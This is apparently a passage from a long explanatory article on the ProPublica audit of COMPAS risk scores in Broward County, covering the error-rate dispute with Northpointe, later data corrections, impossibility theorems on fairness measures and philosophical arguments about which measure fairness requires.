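Northpointe's guide labels COMPAS scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica set its cut-off at 5, so "flagged" here means a medium or high score. The reporters cited the guide's statement that medium and high scores draw more interest from supervision agencies. After they removed people with too short a follow-up, 7,214 defendants remained, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white.

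| | Black, flagged | Black, not flagged | White, flagged | White, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 1,369 | 532 | 505 | 461 |
| No new arrest | 805 | 990 | 349 | 1,139 |
| Total | 2,174 | 1,522 | 854 | 1,600 |

COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, a false positive rate of 45 percent, and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest, a rate of 23 percent. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants. COMPAS had failed to flag 461 of the 966 white defendants with a new arrest (48 percent), compared with 532 of the 1,901 Black defendants with one (28 percent).

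The separate COMPAS score for violence had the same pattern. Its false positive rate was 38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants, and its false negative rate was 38 percent for Black defendants and 63 percent for white defendants. In each group, about four in five of its flags were wrong, which is expected because violent reoffending is so rare.

These figures are sometimes published with the wrong denominator or with none, and ProPublica itself once made the first mistake. In its reply to Northpointe, it wrote that "349 of the 1,488 categorized as higher risk" had no new arrest. But 1,488 is the number of white defendants with no new arrest, and only 854 white defendants were categorized as higher risk. The reply also describes 45 percent of higher-risk Black defendants as misclassified, against 23 percent of white defendants with comparable scores. The true shares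 of higher-risk defendants with no new arrest are 37 percent for Black defendants and 41 percent for white defendants, so the error reverses the direction of the gap. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) cites the 45 and 23 percent for how often Black defendants "were often predicted to be at a higher risk" than they were, without giving a denominator.

### Northpointe's answer

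Northpointe divided the same counts by the number of people flagged. On this measure, called the positive predictive value, 63 percent of flags on Black defendants were right (1,369 of 2,174), compared with 59 percent of flags on white defendants (505 of 854). A judge could therefore interpret a flag in nearly the same way for either group, although flags on white defendants were slightly more likely to be wrong.

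COMPAS's false positive rate was almost twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, even though its flags were wrong slightly less often for Black defendants, because it flagged far more of them. It flagged 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants. Of the 2,174 Black defendants flagged, 805 (37 percent) had no new arrest, compared with 349 (41 percent) of the 854 white defendants flagged. ProPublica calculated each false positive rate by dividing the number of wrong flags by the total number of defendants in that group with no new arrest, and these totals were not very different in size.

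Northpointe said COMPAS flagged Black defendants more often because a larger share of them were later rearrested (51 percent, compared with 39 percent of white defendants). It called the gap in error rates a "natural consequence" of applying unbiased scoring rules to groups with different distributions of scores. ProPublica answered that this was "true, but not the whole story", since a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has an interest in not being flagged, whatever the rates in his group. Mathematicians later proved that when base rates differ, an imperfect instrument cannot satisfy both sides' measures of fairness at once.

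ProPublica also argued from base rates that COMPAS seemed to overestimate risk for Black defendants and underestimate it for white defendants. COMPAS flagged 59 percent of Black defendants, while 51 percent of all Black defendants had a new arrest. For white defendants, the figures were 35 and 39 percent. The share flagged depends on the reporters' choice of cut-off, which weakens this argument. With a cut-off of 8, COMPAS would have flagged about 27 percent of Black defendants and 11 percent of white defendants in a slightly smaller version of the sample, far below the rate of new arrests in both groups.

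### The rejoinder by Flores and colleagues

The most detailed academic critique of ProPublica's audit appeared in September 2016 in a journal published by the federal courts. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued that ProPublica had failed to show any racial bias. Christopher Lowenkamp also helped develop the PSA. The three wrote that they were not endorsing COMPAS, or risk scores at sentencing, but worried that a bad study would drive policymakers back to unaided judgement, which they considered less accurate and possibly more biased.

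They first objected that ProPublica had tested the wrong people. Northpointe built the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, and COMPAS has a different scale for pretrial failure, which ProPublica did not analyse. This is a fair criticism of how the county used the scales, but it doesn't weaken the audit much. Broward's officials were giving judges these scores for pretrial defendants, and an audit should test an instrument as officials use it.

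A better objection is that a COMPAS score cannot be "wrong" about an individual defendant, because it sorts people into bands of probability, much as an insurer sorts drivers, and does not predict that any one of them will be arrested. Slightly more than half of defendants in the medium band had a new arrest, and the score was not mistaken about the rest. Flores and colleagues conclude that forcing the bands into a yes or no discredits the whole false positive analysis. That conclusion is too strong, because a judge deciding on release has to draw a line somewhere, and defendants on the wrong side of it are harmed even if the score was meant only as a probability. But nobody has shown that Broward's judges drew their line at a score of 5.

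Flores and colleagues then ran the tests that psychologists use to check for bias in educational testing, a field where the standard of fairness is close to calibration. They used data on 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's files.

| COMPAS band | New arrest, white defendants | New arrest, Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

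The AUC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. In a regression that used both the score and race to predict new arrests, race added no statistically significant predictive power. The scores were therefore close to calibrated by race. In every small difference shown in the table, Black defendants were arrested more often than white defendants in the same band.

The gap that ProPublica found remains in Flores and colleagues' own results. With the cut-off at 5, their false positive rates are 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants. They recommend repeating the analysis with only the high band flagged, which lowers the rates to 14 and 5 percent, and they describe this as a somewhat different pattern. Both rates are lower, but the ratio between the groups grows from about two to nearly three. ProPublica made the same observation from its own sample,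 where the rates were 16 and 5 percent, in a reply to Northpointe, which had also objected to the cut-off.

Flores and colleagues also found a difference by sex, which they did not discuss. In their regression with age, race and the score, a woman's odds of a new arrest were 39 percent lower than those of a man with the same score. ProPublica had reported the difference more plainly, finding that about 61 percent of men in the high band had a new arrest within two years, against 48 percent of women. By the standard that Flores and colleagues defend, COMPAS was roughly fair by race in Broward but unfair by sex. Northpointe sold a version designed for women, which the county did not use.

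### The claim that race raised the score

ProPublica's second main finding came from a regression that compared Black and white defendants of the same sex and broad age band, with the same number of prior offences, seriousness of charge and later outcome. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score.

Under the published coefficients, a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest has an 18 percent chance of being flagged. A Black man with the same details has a 26 percent chance, which is 45 percent higher. That 45 percent difference applies only to defendants with those details. With five prior offences, the chances are 45 percent for the white defendant and 57 percent for the Black defendant, who is therefore 26 percent more likely to be flagged, though the gap in percentage points is wider.

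Flores and colleagues thought it odd that ProPublica's regression explained a score by a later arrest. ProPublica replied that the regression was meant not to predict arrests but to test whether race was associated with high scores, other things being equal. That purpose is reasonable, but the regression included too few other factors. COMPAS draws on 137 items, and Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found that the public data for Broward contain none of the 12 items on work and education and none of the 10 on drugs and alcohol. If, say, Black defendants had more trouble finding work and COMPAS gave points for that, the regression would attribute those points to race. A critic might find such points just as objectionable, but that would be a different problem from the one ProPublica described.

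Age causes a similar difficulty. Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest raw score anyone received at each age, assuming that these people had no other risk factors. Those scores fall steeply until about 33, less steeply until 50, and then flatten, although Northpointe's documentation implies a straight line. They argue that ProPublica's finding on race also depends on assuming a straight line, and that once they subtract the curved effect of age, COMPAS need not depend on race at all. ProPublica's published table in fact sorts age into three bands and treats everyone from 25 to 45 alike. This has the same weakness, because if the Black defendants in the middle band were younger than the white ones, some of the effect of age would appear as an effect of race.

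ProPublica's reply makes a plain error in interpreting likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher score should change the estimated odds of a new arrest. A higher score multiplied those odds by 1.61 for Black defendants and by 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to have a new arrest than Black defendants with higher scores. They were less likely to have one, because the odds for white defendants started lower. For Black defendants, the starting odds were 1,901 to 1,795, or 1.06, and multiplying by 1.61 gives about 1.7, a 63 percent chance. For white defendants, the starting odds were 0.65, and multiplying by 2.23 gives 1.45, a 59 percent chance.

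### An error in the follow-up period

Researchers used ProPublica's files for three years without noticing that they included people who should have been excluded. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found the error by plotting the dates on which staff had scored the defendants. The records stopped on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica had dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept the 998 who had one.

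Barenstein's correction removes all 998. The table gives the results by race, computed from his counts.

| Measure | Black, original | White, original | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 28% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |

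ProPublica's main finding holds despite the error. The false positive rates are unchanged because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest, and the error added no such people. The false negative rates barely changed because the added people had about the same mix of scores as the others with a new arrest.

The correction weakens Northpointe's case. Its flags were right about half the time, not three-fifths, and the gap between the groups widens from four percentage points to six, with flags correct for 55 percent of Black defendants and 49 percent of white defendants. That difference is larger than chance would easily produce. The rates can still reasonably be called similar, but not equal. Barenstein points out that both Northpointe and Flores et al. had reanalysed the files without spotting the mistake.

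ProPublica dropped the last 756 people on its list, for no reason that Barenstein could find. It also calculated ages as of April 2016, although staff had scored some defendants up to about three years earlier. Some people with long criminal records have very low scores, and Rudin and colleagues suspect errors in the data. Because the COMPAS formula is secret, they could not tell whether the errors were in the questionnaire, the calculation or the court records.

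The evidence for ProPublica's claim about error rates is much stronger than the evidence for its claim that race raises the score, other things being equal. The gap in error rates remains in the corrected data, under a stricter cut-off, and in the tables of ProPublica's critics. The claim about race depends on a regression that leaves out most of what COMPAS measures, and nobody outside the company can run the full one. The evidence also supports Northpointe's claim that a score means about the same for both races, with the reservation about the six points.

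### The Broward files as a benchmark

Computer scientists adopted the data ProPublica published as a standard test for new methods of making predictions fair. *It's COMPASlicated*, a 2021 paper by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, argued that the data are a poor choice for this. The colleagues included Samantha Zottola and Sarah Desmarais, two of the researchers behind the Pennington County study.

Some of their objections are to the files themselves. The cut-off is arbitrary. People with a new arrest were followed for a different length of time from people without one. The two-year window often runs past the end of the case, so an arrest long after the trial counts as a failure even though a bail judge had no reason to consider it. The sheriff's categories treat Hispanic as a race, so they cannot distinguish Black Hispanic defendants from white ones. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same files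 to compare Hispanic with non-Hispanic defendants and reported evidence of disparate impact on Hispanic defendants.

Bao and colleagues' larger objection is to how researchers use the results. A method that equalises error rates in the Broward files equalises errors in predicting recorded arrests, among people whom police had already chosen to arrest. Bao and colleagues deny that this amounts to fairer treatment of anyone in Broward. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) is milder. It credits the files with drawing attention to the subject and lists limits on their further use as a general benchmark.

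Researchers have continued to use the COMPAS files. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticisms but uses the files so that readers can compare its results with an earlier paper's. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses them as its case study. This is harmless for checking that a method runs correctly, but another reanalysis of the same 7,214 people adds very little evidence about courts.

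### Whether other instruments have the same gap

Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army had found a similar pattern in a 2006 study, from which ProPublica borrowed its method. He examined a different commercial instrument, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, among 532 men in a work-release programme. According to ProPublica, the instrument wrongly classified 42.7 percent of the African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7 percent of the white men and 25 percent of the Hispanic men.

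Later audits look more reassuring at first. *Pretrial Assessments* (2024), from the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA), includes a table with 16 validation studies of pretrial instruments that checked for racial bias or disparity. Twelve found none. The exceptions were two studies of Minnesota's instrument, one of the PSA in San Francisco, and one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the problem was limited to missed court dates. APPR, which promotes the PSA, summarises studies in Pierce and Thurston counties that found no significant differences in predictive validity by race or sex. *Testing predictive biases at the intersection of race-ethnicity and sex* (2024) compared Black, white and Hispanic men and women at several sites and found that the PSA predicted consistently for all six groups.

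However, most of these studies use Northpointe's standard, testing whether a score predicts equally well, or means the same thing, in each group. Lawson (2024) calls a failure of that kind test bias and distinguishes it from disparate impact. COMPAS in Broward, with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.70, would have passed several of these tests despite false positive rates of 45 and 23 percent. A "no" in the NAPSA table therefore does not rule out the kind of gap ProPublica found. In Fulton County, where researchers found no evidence of predictive bias in the PSA, non-white defendants had significantly higher rates of missed court dates and new arrests than white defendants. An instrument that reflects those rates accurately will usually have a higher false positive rate for non-white defendants. Such gaps are probably common, and their size depends on the difference in base rates and on the cut-off.

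A one-word verdict can also hide which group a difference favours, or that results vary by measure. The NAPSA table records no racial bias for Kentucky's PSA in 2020. APPR's summary of what appears to be the same research reports a difference in prediction that favours Black defendants: the PSA gave them lower scores for the risk of missing court than white defendants who missed court equally often. In Kane County, Illinois, some measures favoured Black defendants and others favoured white defendants, and the researchers declined to call the PSA either fair or unfair.

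Auditing risk scores by race is difficult partly because the numbers can be small. *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL* (Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen, 2020) covered 6,345 cases from a county where 8 percent of residents are Black, and its comparisons by race and sex were inconclusive, a result easily mistaken for evidence of no disparity.

Some instruments fail even Northpointe's test. *Differential prediction and disparate impact of pretrial risk assessments in practice* (2022) found that Indiana's pretrial instrument predicted less well for Black defendants than for white ones. The most serious recent case comes from the 2025 study of Pennington County, South Dakota, where the PSA's missed-court scale was no better than guessing for Native American defendants. This defect differs from the one in Broward and is in one respect worse. Black defendants in Broward with high scores did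 have more new arrests than those with low scores, so the scores gave judges some information about risk. In Pennington County, a Native American defendant could face stricter conditions because of a score that had no predictive value for defendants like him.

New York City's results show how much the cut-off matters. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang 2025) reports that from 2021 to 2023 the city's instrument recommended release on recognizance in 88 percent of cases, and that this share was consistent across racial and ethnic groups, unlike judges' own decisions. Such a high share in every group limits the false positive rate, though it does not guarantee equal error rates. If 20 of every 100 defendants in a group would miss court, at most 12 of the other 80 would lack a release recommendation, so the false positive rate could not exceed 15 percent. In Broward, with the cut-off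 at 5, the rate for Black defendants was three times that.

### The cause of a gap and its effect on defendants

An audit can identify and measure a gap in error rates, but finding the cause takes other evidence. Rudin and colleagues report that a model using only a defendant's age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. That model uses neither race nor questions about poverty, so a gap in error rates is not by itself a sign that a formula includes either.

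Northpointe attributed the racial gap in COMPAS's error rates to different base rates, but this does not show that the score is free of racial bias. Those base rates are rates of arrest, and the Broward counts cannot show how much they reflect offending and how much they reflect policing. Bao and colleagues quote the legal scholar Sandra Mayson on her time as a public defender in New Orleans, where three past arrests were alarming in a white man's record, while in a Black man's "it suggested only that he had been living in New Orleans".

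The counts also do not measure how the scores affected defendants. A wrong flag harms a defendant if the judge acts on it, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* notes that ProPublica's files do not clearly show whether a defendant was detained before trial. Some of the 805 may have gone home the same day, and others may have stayed in jail for reasons unrelated to COMPAS. Greiner and colleagues point out that validating an instrument provides no information on whether a county is better or worse off using it, because judges may ignore the scores, use them badly, or decide much as they would have anyway. A score with racially uneven errors could even reduce the racial gap in detention, if judges' decisions without it had been more uneven still. To measure a score's effect, researchers need to know what the judge decided in each case, but ProPublica's tables have only the score and the arrest.

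## Mathematical results on why fairness measures conflict

ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the same counts because, when two groups have different base rates, an imperfect instrument cannot have the same positive predictive value and the same error rates in both. Several research teams proved this in 2016 and early 2017. The proofs take a few lines of algebra, but philosophers have not settled the much harder question of whether the result matters for fairness.

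### An identity from the error table

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found the conflict in the ordinary table of right and wrong flags. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, so that *pN* of them have a new arrest. The instrument misses a share of these people equal to the false negative rate (FNR) and correctly flags the other *pN*(1 − FNR). If the positive predictive value (PPV) is 60 percent, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 right ones. In general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each right one, and multiplying the two expressions gives the number of wrong flags. The false positive rate (FPR) divides that number by the (1 − *p*)*N* people with no new arrest. *N* cancels, leaving

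FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The derivation makes no assumption about how the instrument works, so the identity also holds for a judge's intuitive predictions. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of *p*/(1 − *p*), their false positive rates must differ.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, flagged | 300 | 180 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 200 | 120 |
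| No new arrest, flagged | 200 | 120 |
| No new arrest, not flagged | 300 | 580 |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| **False positive rate** | **40%** | **17%** |

In this invented example, each group has 1,000 people. The instrument wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in group A who had no new arrest, and 120 of the 700 in group B.

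Equalizing the false positive rates would make either the false negative rates or the PPVs unequal. To lower group A's false positive rate to 17 percent while keeping its PPV at 60 percent, the instrument could flag only about 214 people in that group, and it would miss 74 percent of those with a new arrest. Raising group B's false positive rate to 40 percent with the same false negative rate would wrongly flag 160 more people and reduce that group's PPV to 39 percent.

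Chouldechova also calculated how the gap affects punishment under a simple policy that gives flagged people a longer penalty than everyone else. Among people with no new arrest, the difference between the groups' average penalties is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag adds 12 months, those in group A serve 2.7 months more on average than those in group B.

A flag can have equal PPV in two groups without being calibrated. In the example, flagged people have a 60 percent chance of arrest in either group, but unflagged people have a 40 percent chance in group A and a 17 percent chance in group B. Chouldechova points out that calibrated scores can also produce unequal PPV. Suppose a flag covers two scores, one meaning a 50 percent chance of arrest and the other 80 percent. If a larger share of one group's flagged members have the higher score, that group's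 PPV is higher even though each score is calibrated. This may explain part of the six-point gap in PPV in the corrected Broward data.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey *Algorithmic Fairness* uses the wrong denominator for the false positive rate, defining it as the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged. That share is 1 − PPV, so under this definition ProPublica and Northpointe would have been measuring the same thing, and their measures would not conflict.

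### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's identity concerns a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions:

1. *Calibration within groups.* In each group, among people with a score of *v*, the expected share with the outcome is *v*. This is stricter than calibration as defined so far, because the score must also be the correct probability.
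2. *Balance for the negative class.* People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
3. *Balance for the positive class.* People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that scores can meet all three conditions only if the known facts about people allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates.

The proof starts from calibration. If ten people have a score of 0.3, their scores add up to 3, and three of them have the outcome. Adding up over all scores, the total score in a group equals the number of its members with the outcome. Now let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. Under the two balance conditions, *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. In a group with base rate *p*, therefore,

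(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)](1 − *y*).

A base rate of 50 percent gives *x* = 1 − *y*, and a base rate of 30 percent gives *x* = (3/7)(1 − *y*). Both equations hold for the same *x* and *y* only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which is perfect prediction. If people with a new arrest have an average score of 0.6 in each group, those without one must average 0.40 in the group with the 50 percent base rate and 0.17 in the other group.

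When base rates are equal, an instrument that gives everybody the same score meets all three conditions, but a more informative one may still fail. The exception for perfect prediction does not help courts in practice, because their instruments have AUCs around 0.6 to 0.8. Leaving race out of the formula or replacing the formula with a person does not avoid the conflict either, since the proof covers every way of assigning scores.

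### One cut-off for everyone

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, started with the decision to detain or release a defendant after scoring. They sought to maximize the expected number of violent crimes that detention prevents, minus a fixed cost *c* for each person detained, measured in units of crime. Detaining someone whose chance of committing a violent crime is *r* adds *r* − *c* to this total on average. The best rule is therefore to detain everyone whose risk exceeds *c* and release everyone else, regardless of group.

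Separate cut-offs do worse by this standard. Suppose a court detains members of one group at a risk of 20 percent or more and members of another at 10 percent or more. It will release people in the first group with a risk of 18 percent while holding people in the second with a risk of 12 percent. If it instead held 100 of those people from the first group and released 100 from the second, it would hold the same number of people and prevent six more crimes.

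To estimate the practical downside of fairness requirements, Corbett-Davies and colleagues fitted their own risk model, which did not use race, to data on 3,377 Broward defendants. They compared rules that would each detain 30 percent of defendants. A single cut-off would have detained 40 percent of Black and 18 percent of white defendants. Among defendants with no violent arrest within two years, it would have detained 32 percent of those who were Black and 14 percent of those who were white. They then tested rules that had to meet various kinds of equality.

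| Requirement | Detainees whom a single cut-off would release | Rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The theorem is sound, but the 7 percent is a rough estimate for one county. "Crime" here means a recorded arrest for violence within two years. The study included people with an early violent arrest but required everyone else to have two years without one, so it probably shares the follow-up error later found in ProPublica's files.

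The objective is open to dispute because it assigns every detention the same cost, *c*. It also ignores long-term effects, which is why Corbett-Davies and colleagues call it "immediate utility". If a week in jail would make one defendant lose a job but do little harm to another, *c* differs between them, and the same reasoning leads to different cut-offs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a version of this argument to the philosopher Robert Long, who would set different cut-offs for two groups if mistakes harmed one of them more.

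Corbett-Davies and colleagues also showed that false positive rates depend on how widely risk is spread within a group, so they can differ between groups with the same base rate and cut-off. For example, a court might detain anyone with a risk above 30 percent, and two groups of 200 people might each have an average risk of 20 percent. In one group everyone has a risk of 20 percent, so the court detains nobody and the false positive rate is zero. In the other, 100 people have a risk of 5 percent and 100 have a risk of 35 percent. The court detains the higher-risk 100, including 65 of the group's 160 people who would not have offended, so the false positive rate is 41 percent.

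An error rate averages over everyone on one side of the cut-off, including people far from it, so it can't show whether a court held one group to a stricter standard. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. To test for a stricter standard, a researcher needs to look at the people whom the court only just detained.

Calibrated scores and a single cut-off do not rule out discrimination either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In each race, 20 percent of defendants reoffend. The official gives Black defendants scores of 10, 20 or 40 percent according to their individual risk, gives every white defendant a score of 20 percent, and detains anyone who scores above 30 percent. The scores are calibrated, but the official has discriminated by ignoring information about the white defendants' individual risk.

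### Hedden's coins and rooms

Since no useful instrument can satisfy every measure when base rates differ, it matters which of them fairness actually requires. Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, considers eleven proposed measures and argues that it requires at most one, calibration within groups. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a perfectly fair procedure can violate a measure, then fairness does not require that measure.
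2. Give each person, at random, a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then send each person at random to room A or room B. A procedure that reads the label, uses it as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5 is perfectly fair. It pays no attention to the rooms, and the labels have nothing to do with them.
3. For some distributions of coins, this procedure violates all the measures except calibration.
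4. Fairness therefore requires none of the others.

For the third premise, Hedden puts 20 people in each room. Room A has twelve coins labelled 0.75 and eight labelled 0.125, and room B has ten labelled 0.6 and ten labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at the labelled rates, each room gets ten heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, coin lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
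| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The error rates differ even though the base rates are equal, because room A has mostly clear cases and room B has coins that are nearly even. Equal base rates therefore do not guarantee equal error rates, although people sometimes assume they do.

Most objections concern the second premise, particularly whether a result about rooms applies to races. Hedden admits that rooms have no history of oppression and do not influence what coins people hold, but replies that a single counterexample is enough. It is enough to refute the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but not the narrower claim that fairness requires them between groups with a history like that of Black and white Americans. The encyclopedia describes a similar view, held by Seth Lazar and Jake Stone,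 that background injustice can give people a reason to care about differences in a model's performance that would otherwise be unobjectionable.

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply, written with three colleagues, which argues that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. Predictions about coins and defendants do differ, because a coin's label is a fact about that coin, whereas a PSA score of 4 for missing court reflects how often other defendants with similar histories missed court. An error due to pure chance in one's own coin is easier to accept than an error due to being grouped with strangers.

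The coin example rules out the rival measures but gives no reason to favour calibration, so Hedden argues for calibration separately. If a score of 7 meant one probability for men and another for women, a judge would have to interpret it differently by sex, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that everyone belongs to many groups. COMPAS in Broward was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Whether a Black woman's score "means the same" as a white woman's or a Black man's therefore depends on which groups are compared, and calibration by race does not establish which comparison is right for her. No imperfect instrument can be calibrated for every group, because the people it gets wrong are themselves a group. Hu thinks the same problem affects every attempt to infer fairness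 for an individual from group statistics. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Benjamin Eva answers that only socially significant groups are likely to matter. That helps, but race, sex and their combinations are all socially significant.

Lippert-Rasmussen adds in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

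Hu's objection refutes the idea that calibration guarantees each defendant a score with one consistent meaning. Still, a court that knows its scores are miscalibrated by race knows that it is systematically misjudging one race's risk, and it can hardly defend using them as before. Hedden allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, and that a fair score can be used unfairly.

### Hellman's case for looking at errors

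Deborah Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the two sides' measures differ in purpose: predictive value is relevant to what to believe about a person, and error rates are relevant to what to do. In one example, a paediatrician recommended rabies shots for a baby after a bat got into the house, although the baby almost certainly had not been bitten, because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one. In both examples, the right action depends on how serious a mistake would be as well as on how likely it is that the bite or punch happened.

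Hellman therefore does not consider unequal accuracy alone enough to show unfairness. If an exam measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's, whether men have a complaint depends on whether the errors raise or lower their marks.

Hellman's preferred measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. A standard of proof can also be written as a balance between the two kinds of error, as in William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If juries convicted white defendants only on proof beyond reasonable doubt but convicted Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, that would clearly be racial discrimination. An instrument that leans towards false positives for one race and false negatives for the other similarly appears to apply two standards. COMPAS leaned this way in Broward.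 In the worked example, the ratio is 1 for group A and 0.43 for group B.

Hellman then concedes that an unequal error ratio can mislead. Blackstone's balance applies to people with the same evidence against them, while error rates cover everybody, including the clear cases. If one group's records show more signs of risk, an instrument that weighs errors identically for both groups will still flag more of that group's members, both correctly and incorrectly. This infra-marginality problem also arises in Hedden's rooms, where the ratios are 3 and 1. Hellman therefore holds that an unequal ratio only suggests unfairness and gives officials a reason to investigate the data and the causes of the difference.

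Hellman and Hedden disagree less about unequal error rates than their conclusions suggest. Both regard them as evidence, but not proof, that something may be wrong. They differ mainly over calibration. Hedden considers a lack of calibration unfair, while Hellman considers it a problem of knowledge that may or may not be unfair to someone.

Hellman also disagrees with Aziz Huq, one of Corbett-Davies's co-authors, about whom to count. Hellman compares only the people whom the instrument scores. Huq would weigh the harm to wrongly flagged Black defendants against the benefit to Black people who would otherwise have been victims, because much violent crime happens within racial groups. His test requires much more information than any audit of error rates provides, but it includes potential victims, whom the table leaves out.

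### Unequal base rates as the injustice

All these arguments take the base rates as given, but some critics think the injustice lies in the base rates themselves. The records may be wrong. Even if equal shares of group A and group B committed crimes, heavier policing of group A could produce the recorded base rates of 50 and 30 percent, and with them the gap in false positive rates. The identity would still hold, because it applies regardless of where *p* comes from. Hellman advises putting more effort into checking the data when the error rates diverge.

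Even if the records are accurate, the difference may result from an earlier wrong. Hellman gives the example of a parole board that counts childhood abuse against prisoners because abused people reoffend more often. The prediction may be correct, but the board uses one injustice as a reason for another hardship. Hellman calls this compounding injustice, and more accurate data would not fix it.

Some critics think the theorems matter less than they seem to. The encyclopedia quotes Ben Green and Lily Hu, who say that treating an incompatibility of statistics as an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, and that researchers should study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare. For bail decisions, that would mean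 counting the jobs lost, weeks spent in jail and crimes suffered by each group.

The criticism is a good reason to distrust some data and to spend money outside the courtroom. It is less useful to a judge, who cannot fix anyone's schooling and must still decide whom to release. Hedden similarly argues that if a congestion charge falls hardest on poor drivers, keeping it and cutting poorer people's income tax may be better than abandoning it.

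### Ways out

A court can equalize error rates by setting a different cut-off for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a calibrated score and base rates of 50 and 30 percent, where no common cut-off closes the gap in error rates. With separate cut-offs, however, two defendants with the same risk may get different decisions because of their race. Those the encyclopedia describes as defending equal care for each group might accept that, but anyone who thinks equality means holding everyone to the same standard will not.

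Hellman would use race earlier, to decide which facts count toward a defendant's score. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black ones. If so, an instrument that counted it only for white defendants would be more accurate for both groups.

*Approximate parity.* The theorems rule out exact equality, but courts do not need it. If the base rates in the worked example were 32 and 30 percent, the false positive rates would be 19 and 17 percent, and few people would object. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which all three conditions can nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. However, it does not give courts a numerical threshold for what counts as close enough.

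Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, do give one. They consider scores that are correct for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. For such scores, a weighted sum of the miscalibration between groups and the differences in average score among people with the same outcome always equals

mean squared error × (group A's share of people with the outcome − its share of people without it).

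They call this product the total unfairness budget. In the worked example, a flag counts as a score of 60 percent and no flag as a score of 27 percent, which are the arrest rates among flagged and unflagged people when both groups are combined. The mean squared error of these scores is 0.213. Group A makes up 62.5 percent of the people with a new arrest and 41.7 percent of those without, a difference of 0.208. Multiplying the error by this difference gives a budget of 0.044. Three-quarters of the budget is miscalibration among people without a flag. A designer could remove that miscalibration by changing whom the instrument flags, while keeping the same overall accuracy.

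| | Original, group A | Original, group B | Calibrated, group A | Calibrated, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 500 | 300 | 700 | 100 |
| New arrests among flagged | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| New arrests among not flagged | 40% | 17% | 27% | 27% |
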